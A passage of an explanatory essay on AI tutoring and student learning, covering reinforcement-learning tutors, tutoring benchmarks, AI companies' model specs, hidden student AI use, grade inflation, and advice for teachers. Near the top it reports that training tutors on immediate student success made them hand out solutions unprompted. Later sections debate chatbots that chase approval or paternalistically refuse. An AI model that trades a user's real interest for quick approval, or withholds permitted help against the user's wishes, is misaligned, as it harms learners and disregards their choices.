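| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With no penalty, training made the model give away the solution three times as often, without being told to. Companies don't train chatbots on exactly this reward, but the result shows that rewarding immediate success can be enough to make a model hand out answers. The largest penalty in the table nearly stopped the model from giving away solutions, but it also reduced the student's success.

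LearnLM almost never revealed the solution, but it barely helped the simulated student. It did help real students in Britain when teachers checked its messages, so the simulated student may be a poor guide to how children respond.

The test also had a flaw. The simulated student retried the same problem with the tutor's words still in view, so it could simply copy. Macina and Sachan, who had both worked on the 2025 paper, fixed this with Kapur in *The Assistance Dilemma*. In their version, the student gets a new problem with the same structure and can see only its own side of the conversation. They calculate its improvement as

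gain = (success after − success before) ÷ (1 − success before)

A student that could solve 40% of such problems before the conversation and 55% afterwards has a gain of 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 0.25, or a quarter of the possible improvement. A tutor that states something false or gives the solution gets a fixed penalty, whatever the gain.

When the researchers removed the penalties, a small model gave away the solution in 61% of conversations instead of 31%, but the simulated student's gain hardly changed (0.23 instead of 0.25). Copying doesn't hurt the simulated student, so training a tutor to avoid giving answers requires the penalties. In the Turkish trial, by contrast, students who could get answers from GPT-4 did worse in the exam. The researchers compared the versions with and without penalties using only one size of model and one training run for each.

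Training also changed how their largest model, EDUARDO-27B, taught. It asked students to justify their reasoning in 22% of its moves, up from 9%, but stopped setting them work to do alone. The benefits of independent work appear over several problems, and each training conversation covered only one. So the tutor still favored short-term results, though less than a chatbot trained on ratings of single replies does. It also rarely encouraged students, because the reward did not include encouragement. *PEARL* (2026), another attempt to train tutors on whole conversations, includes emotional support in the reward.

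A more powerful model doesn't necessarily make a better simulated student. In *StudentSim* (2026), researchers trained chess tutors with feedback from different simulated students. The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student was less accurate than one that had no reinforcement learning, mainly because it made more severe factual errors. Expert reviewers judged that the tutor improved when the student was a model trained to behave like real students.

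### Scoring tutors without students

Trials with students are slow and expensive, so developers often compare tutors on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can solve problems, find a student's mistake and write a teacher's next message. The researchers trained a small model to rate these messages, using pairs of more and less effective teacher messages, so it scores hints and questions higher than answers. The "win rate" is how often a model's message scores higher than the one a real teacher wrote.

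In a 2025 study, a model specialised in mathematics solved 88% of the problems but had a win rate of 6%. A small general model, Llama 3.2 3B, solved 60% and had a win rate of 64%. The researchers concluded that there is a trade-off between expertise and teaching. But the best problem-solver they tested, an early LearnLM model, solved 94% and also had a win rate of 64%, so a model can be good at both.

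More recent results support this. Macina, Kapur and Sachan found win rates of 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 78% for Gemini 3.6 Flash on messages from the middle of a conversation. Training raised EDUARDO-27B's win rate from 82% to 89% without changing its ability to solve problems. On a second set of conversations, from Eedi, its win rate fell from 84% to 82%.

A higher win rate than a teacher's doesn't mean students would learn more, because the scoring model rates a single message without any information about what the student does with it. People who rate chatbot replies have the same limitation, but they may prefer answers where the scoring model rates hints higher.

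Even the share of solutions given away depends heavily on the test. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B gave away 29% of solutions in the 2025 paper but 93% in the 2026 one. The trained tutor from 2025 gave away 83% in the later test, which used different problems and a different AI judge. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of this research, warns that judges and simulated students are part of the method and can affect the results.

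Another benchmark, TutorMoments, scores whole conversations with a simulated student on a scale from 0 to 1. Macina, Kapur and Sachan ran it once with plain instructions and once with instructions that included the scoring criteria.

| Tutor | Demands rigour, plain | Demands rigour, told the criteria | Avoids too much help, plain | Avoids too much help, told the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
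| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| EDUARDO-27B | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Scores naturally rise when a model is given the criteria. Still, the general-purpose models could evidently hold back the answer and ask for reasoning once someone told them how, which supports the use of instructions in study modes. It also means that a company could choose to make its ordinary chatbot behave more like a teacher.

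### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, aimed for models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. The version of 29 October 2026 makes human agency one of five central values and calls for models to help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports new principles for strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave this way.

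The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec warns against two opposite mistakes. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage saying that a model fails its users if it "optimizes for immediate approval", which is close to Liu and colleagues' complaint. The same passage warns that a model is being paternalistic if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out something the user might regret, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as the user's decision.

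Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an OpenAI example in which a user has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate cake, ChatGPT should check whether they want to make an exception, and order it if they do. By the same logic, if a student had asked ChatGPT not to give her answers before an exam and then requested one, it would check with her once and give the answer if she insisted. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to set rules for themselves that take real effort to undo.

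Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants a piece of code but no lesson in how to write it. It makes an exception if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. A student preparing for a test would often fit one of these descriptions, but Claude can apply the rule only if the conversation shows that they do.

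### The student's request and the student's interest

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants models to follow legitimate instructions even when some people would disagree with the result, because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". There are also practical reasons to give the answer. A chatbot that guesses wrongly about why someone wants an answer wastes their time, and one that refuses may send a student to another app. A beginner may also need the full solution as a worked example.

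One argument for protecting students is that people can badly misjudge their own learning, as the undergraduates who only reread a passage did. Another is that many students are children, and schools already set limits for them that would insult adults, such as taking their phones away during a test.

Liu and colleagues doubt that Socratic chatbots, which teach by asking questions, will help more than marginally. They call such measures "band-aids" because the temptation to hand over the work remains. But they say nobody yet knows whether a Socratic AI could avoid the loss of persistence they found, and that it is worth testing because people who asked for hints did better. It therefore seems too early to dismiss the idea.

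The mentor in their example talks to the student rather than refusing to help, and a chatbot can do the same without overruling anyone. If the conversation suggests homework, the chatbot could ask once whether the student wants a hint first, and respect the reply. An adult who just wants the answer would lose a few seconds. One question is easy to dismiss, so there is a good case for a firmer default for younger students, such as study hours set by a parent.

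## How students and teachers can tell whether learning happened

A student who turns down a hint may sincerely believe she already understands the method. In Science News Explores, Robbie Torney advises asking "Who's doing most of the work?" Answering that also requires the student to judge her own understanding, since she has to notice how much the AI is doing and know whether she could manage without it.

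Even an expert can find it hard to tell whether AI is helping a student learn. *Are Teens Just Using AI to Cheat?* (Prothero, 2026) describes how Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, watched his teenage son use ChatGPT on a mathematics problem. ChatGPT broke the problem into steps, but Robb couldn't tell whether his son was getting the support he needed or being spoon-fed. Robb would have learned more if his son had tried a similar problem the next day without ChatGPT.

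### What students think they have learned

In the Turkish trial, Bastani and colleagues also looked at how much students thought they had learned. Dolan reports that students with GPT Base felt they had learned as much as the others, although they scored 17% lower than the control group on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, but their scores matched the control group's. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, even high achievers were too optimistic.

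In both groups, students' beliefs about their learning fell between their practice results, which were much better than the control group's, and their exam results. They may have allowed for the AI's help somewhat, but not enough. This was hard to judge because no student could see how she would have done with a textbook.

Students can misjudge their learning even without AI. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. The researchers randomly split each course between two rooms for two lessons. In the first lesson, students in one room tried problems in small groups before the instructor showed them the solutions. In the other room, the instructor solved the same problems while students listened and filled in the answers. The rooms swapped methods for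 the second lesson, which covered a new topic. Both rooms received the same handouts and solutions.

After each lesson, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a test with 12 multiple-choice questions. When they had tried the problems themselves, they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than after a lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, a typical student in the problem-solving class would be at about the 68th percentile of the lecture class for test scores and the 29th for how much they felt they had learned.

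Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly, while a fluent lecture made the material seem easy. Like that lecture, a chatbot's worked solution gives the student a clear method and leaves her little to do. The experiment therefore supports Torney's warning about work that feels easy, but it also shows why students might not follow his advice, since they will probably think help is working if it feels smooth and clear.

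The mismatch may depend on experience. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. But medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning, though the material could also explain the difference. If experience matters, 13-year-olds learning algebra are probably worse judges of their own learning than Harvard students.

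Recent surveys on AI and confidence are harder to interpret. Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn* describes a 2026 survey of 468 Chinese undergraduates. Those who relied more on digital tools were more confident in their own thinking and did better on measures of critical thinking, persistence and depth of learning. But in a 2025 survey of 666 people, those who used AI more often had lower critical-thinking scores. If the Chinese students rated their own learning, as people usually do in surveys, overconfidence could have raised their scores even if they hadn't learned more. Neither survey can show whether AI caused the differences.

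### What students say about their AI use

Students may also hide how much they use AI. In *Artificial Integrity*, Sina Rismanchian, who worked on the ALEKS study, and colleagues looked for this among 70 undergraduates (81 in an earlier version). *Measuring Students’ Use of AI in Short Answer Questions*, a conference summary that appears to describe the same project, explains the method. The researchers recruited students from philosophy courses to take an online course on intellectual virtues, and told them only afterwards that the study was about AI. They looked for pasted text, formatting code copied from a chatbot, and answers finished suspiciously fast. Two people also read a sample of answers for signs of AI.

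Rismanchian and colleagues report in the ALEKS paper that 20% of the students relied heavily on chatbots for all their written assignments. Between 41% and 70% had a chatbot do most of the work at least once, depending on which signs the researchers counted. More than half of the students who showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

The rate of denial in one philosophy course doesn't apply to every survey, so a survey in which 40% admit using AI doesn't necessarily mean that 80% do, as it would if half of all users denied it. Students have more to lose by admitting that a chatbot wrote their coursework than by telling an anonymous pollster that they sometimes ask it for help. In the Pew Research Center survey that Prothero describes, 43% of US teenagers said they used AI to solve mathematics problems, and one in ten said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. The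 second figure is probably less reliable, because relying on a chatbot that much is more embarrassing to admit. Similarly, students in SIAM's poll had little reason to hide that they used AI, but some may have said "I always try the problem first" because they wanted to seem conscientious.

How researchers ask about cheating can affect how many students admit it. In a 2024 survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 US public research universities, 9% of AI users said they had used it to cheat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside college AI cheating wars* (2026). Rismanchian and colleagues cite surveys designed to reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer, in which 20 to 34% of college students admitted it. The surveys covered different students, so differences in honesty may explain only part of the gap.

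Asking students about their classmates' AI use doesn't reliably show whether they under-report their own. The Hechinger Report describes a survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates in which 60% said they used AI and 90% believed that the average student did, and suggests that students may be under-reporting their use. But if 60% of students use AI, the average student does use it, so the 90% could be right even if everyone answered honestly.

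The Chinese study also relied on students to report their own AI use, so any who hid it would have been counted in the comparison group of students who never took up AI. Few of them can have been heavy users, because that group's exam scores didn't fall. If some were, the study would have slightly underestimated the harm.

A more detailed record of students' AI use may help. In *Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (2026), 145 university students, nearly all in their first semester, had to submit their AI conversations each week or declare that they hadn't used AI. Over ten weeks, 105 students submitted 962 prompts and 40 said they never used it. These records show what students asked, which a questionnaire can't, but they contain only the conversations students chose to submit.

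### How often AI gets school mathematics wrong

Tiago C.P., the Colorado student, says he can catch an AI mistake "at least a quarter of the time". That would not have been surprising a few years ago. GPT-4 got about half of the Turkish practice problems wrong in 2023, and Education Week reported in 2024 that chatbots regularly made calculation errors or used faulty logic.

Current models do much better. In the 2025 MathTutorBench tests, the best model at solving problems got 94% of them right, and today's chatbots seldom get an ordinary typed equation wrong.

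Tiago's estimate could still be accurate if he meant a whole homework session rather than a single answer. Suppose a chatbot gets 3% of problems wrong and its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance of at least one mistake in ten problems is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about a quarter. He might also use an older model, or photograph his homework instead of typing it.

A chatbot can misread a photograph of a problem and then do the algebra correctly. If it reads 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 as 3(x + 4) = 2x + 5, it will get x = −7. The student can catch the error by comparing the first line of the reply with her worksheet, or by putting −7 into the original equation, where the left side comes to −33 and the right side to −9. Graphs and geometry diagrams are harder to check this way because the reply may never state how the chatbot read them.

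Students are less likely to learn a wrong method from a more accurate chatbot, but copying from it is also more rewarding. If the Turkish students had copied ten answers from GPT-4, about five would have been right, while a current chatbot would probably give them nine or ten. Students also have less reason to check the answers. A student who checks a hundred and finds three mistakes may well stop checking, even though it was the only mathematics she was still doing. Teachers lose a clue too, because the same strange wrong answer on several worksheets used to suggest copying.

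### What homework marks still show

Suppose 12 students in a class of 30 understand a topic and do well on the homework. Before chatbots, perhaps two of the other 18 copied from a friend. The teacher would then see 14 good pieces of homework, 12 of them (86%) from students who understood the topic. If nine of the 18 now copy from a chatbot, the teacher sees 21 good pieces, only 12 of them (57%) from students who understand the topic.

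A good homework mark is therefore much weaker evidence of learning than it used to be. In this example, a bad mark is as informative as ever, because all nine students who hand in poor work need help. But nine others need help just as much, and the teacher can't identify them from their homework because their marks are good. In China, the students who finished their homework fastest had high homework scores but did very badly in exams.

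Course grades usually combine homework with exams, so AI should affect them less. Two large studies of US universities seem to disagree about how much. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analysed more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a university in Texas. He used syllabuses written before ChatGPT's release to measure how much of each course's work was writing or coding, which AI does well. In courses with more of this work, the share of A grades rose 13 percentage points more than in other courses. The rise was larger where homework counted for more of the grade. If students had learned more, their grades should have risen just as much in courses that relied on in-class exams.

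Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, found no reliable effect of AI availability on average grades at the University of Michigan. They classified courses by how much of the grade came from work students could do with AI out of the instructor's sight, such as problem sets, essays and open-notes exams.

| | Texas | Michigan |
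|---|---|---|
| Data | 507,076 course enrolments, 2018–2025 | 138,386 students, 2016–2025 |
| Courses expected to change most | Those with more writing and coding | Those with more unsupervised graded work |
| Effect on average grade (4-point scale) | +0.12 | Not reliably different from zero; at most 0.11 |

The results are closer than they look. If 13 in every 100 students got an A instead of a B, the average grade would rise by 0.13 points, so Chirikov's large rise in A grades and small rise in the average are much the same finding. The Michigan data rule out only an effect above 0.11. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues say that most of their estimates are not statistically distinguishable from his, and that the studies differ more in interpretation than in the size of their estimates.

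The pandemic makes the Michigan estimate uncertain. Courses moved online in 2020 and 2021, and instructors probably marked more leniently. Courses then returned to normal at different speeds just before ChatGPT came out. The researchers find no clear effect of AI on grades if they assume the pandemic's effects had faded completely, and a small rise if they assume those effects were permanent. Instructors had also been moving back towards assessments that are harder to do with AI, which could have kept grades down.

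The Michigan study is more relevant to mathematics because its measure of exposure to AI includes problem sets. A calculus course with weekly problem sets but no writing or coding would count as barely exposed in Chirikov's data. Neither study measured learning. The Michigan researchers found that students' pre-college test scores predicted their grades about as well as before, which suggests that students still rank in much the same order by grades. But that order could stay the same even if everyone were learning somewhat less.

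Teachers can make a grade more informative by reporting homework and test scores separately. A student with 100% for homework and 50% in tests gets 75% if the two count equally and 60% if homework counts for a fifth. Neither grade shows the gap between the two scores, which is what the student most needs to know. Chirikov warns that students with inflated grades may overestimate their mastery and put too little work into basic skills.

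### What students can do

Self-testing without AI has the best evidence, including Roediger and Karpicke's experiment comparing recall with rereading. A student who closes the chatbot and solves 4(x − 3) = 3x + 2 the next day finds out whether she can still do it, and gets useful practice even if she succeeds. Solving a problem right after the explanation is a weaker test because she may just be copying the pattern from memory.

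AI can supply the questions. Tiago uses it to generate sample problems before tests, and teachers in SIAM's survey suggested using it to look for gaps in a student's knowledge. The chatbot shouldn't offer hints until the student has finished, or she will seem to know more than she does. But students may not think of using AI this way. The University of Maryland had expected students to use its AI assistant to make practice quizzes, according to Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026). Only about 15% of those with access used the assistant, and they mostly asked it for answers.

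The evidence for adding "Don't give me the answer" to a request is indirect. The closest test is of GPT Tutor, whose users avoided the exam loss but did no better than students with a textbook. GPT Tutor was also given the correct solutions, and students couldn't change its instructions, whereas a student who types the phrase herself can ask for the answer in her next message. The phrase is easy to add and might prevent some copying, but there is little reason to expect it to improve learning by itself.

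Amelie M. also recommends asking "What are different ways I could solve this?" A chatbot may well respond with several complete solutions, so the question is more useful after a student has solved the problem and can compare her method with the others.

### What teachers can do

Teaching students how to use AI is a popular idea with mixed results. Only one of the two trials of written guidance that Contractor and Reyes describe found a gain. Robb recommends clear rules about when students may use AI for an assignment. These would at least reduce confusion, since the Los Angeles Times reports that surveys by Lee Rainie of Elon University have found no consensus on what counts as cheating with AI. But students can follow every rule and still overestimate what they have learned. Teachers could show them this by having them predict their scores before an unaided quiz and then compare their predictions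 with the results.

Supervised tests are the most reliable way to find out what students can do alone. In the ALEKS placement tests, the signs of AI use disappeared when students were supervised. But supervision is burdensome, especially outside a classroom. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles told the Los Angeles Times that one course required a mirror showing their whole desk during an online test, and another required an oral exam on video with their arms crossed or their hands behind their heads. Princeton recently dropped its 133-year-old ban on supervising exams, partly because of AI, according to Fortune (2026). Rismanchian and colleagues warn that supervising every test would be hardest for colleges with the least money.

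Schools have an advantage in checking for learning because their students are already in a room with a teacher. A weekly ten-minute quiz on paper is easy to run and gives students practice at recalling the method. It also spares teachers from having to prove who did the homework, since a student who fails the quiz needs help whether or not she copied. An answer such as "x = 17" doesn't show whether a student or a chatbot worked it out, and false accusations are a growing problem at universities.

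Asking students to explain their homework aloud is promising, but the evidence is anecdotal. In *AI in Math*, the newsletter writer tomdaccordai describes Bret Xu, a New York teacher whose students explain their mathematical reasoning aloud using a tool called Snorkl. The students groan when he announces it, which the writer takes as a sign that they have to think. In Crooked Timber's *The essay isn’t dead* (2026), a university teacher who had planned short oral checks on 22 essays found no sign that AI had written any of them. The prospect of being questioned may have deterred students from using AI to write their essays, but the teacher had also given feedback on their abstracts beforehand and described the class as unusually engaged.

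Students can memorise an explanation, so a teacher learns more by changing the problem slightly. A student who has solved 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 should be able to say what would happen if the 2x were 3x. Both sides would then have 3x, leaving −12 = 5, so there would be no solution. At three minutes each, questioning a class of 30 takes 90 minutes, but questioning five randomly chosen students a week takes 15 minutes and gives everyone a reason to prepare.

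Rismanchian and colleagues prefer to set more problems that AI handles badly, such as the graph problems in ALEKS. The time students spent on these problems stayed stable after ChatGPT's release, so the format probably discouraged copying. No trial has shown that switching to such problems improves learning, and students who practise graphs instead of word problems will get less practice at turning a situation into an equation. The researchers call the boundary of what AI can solve "a moving target" because newer models can interpret images and some can operate a web browser, so problems that AI handles badly this year may not discourage copying next year.
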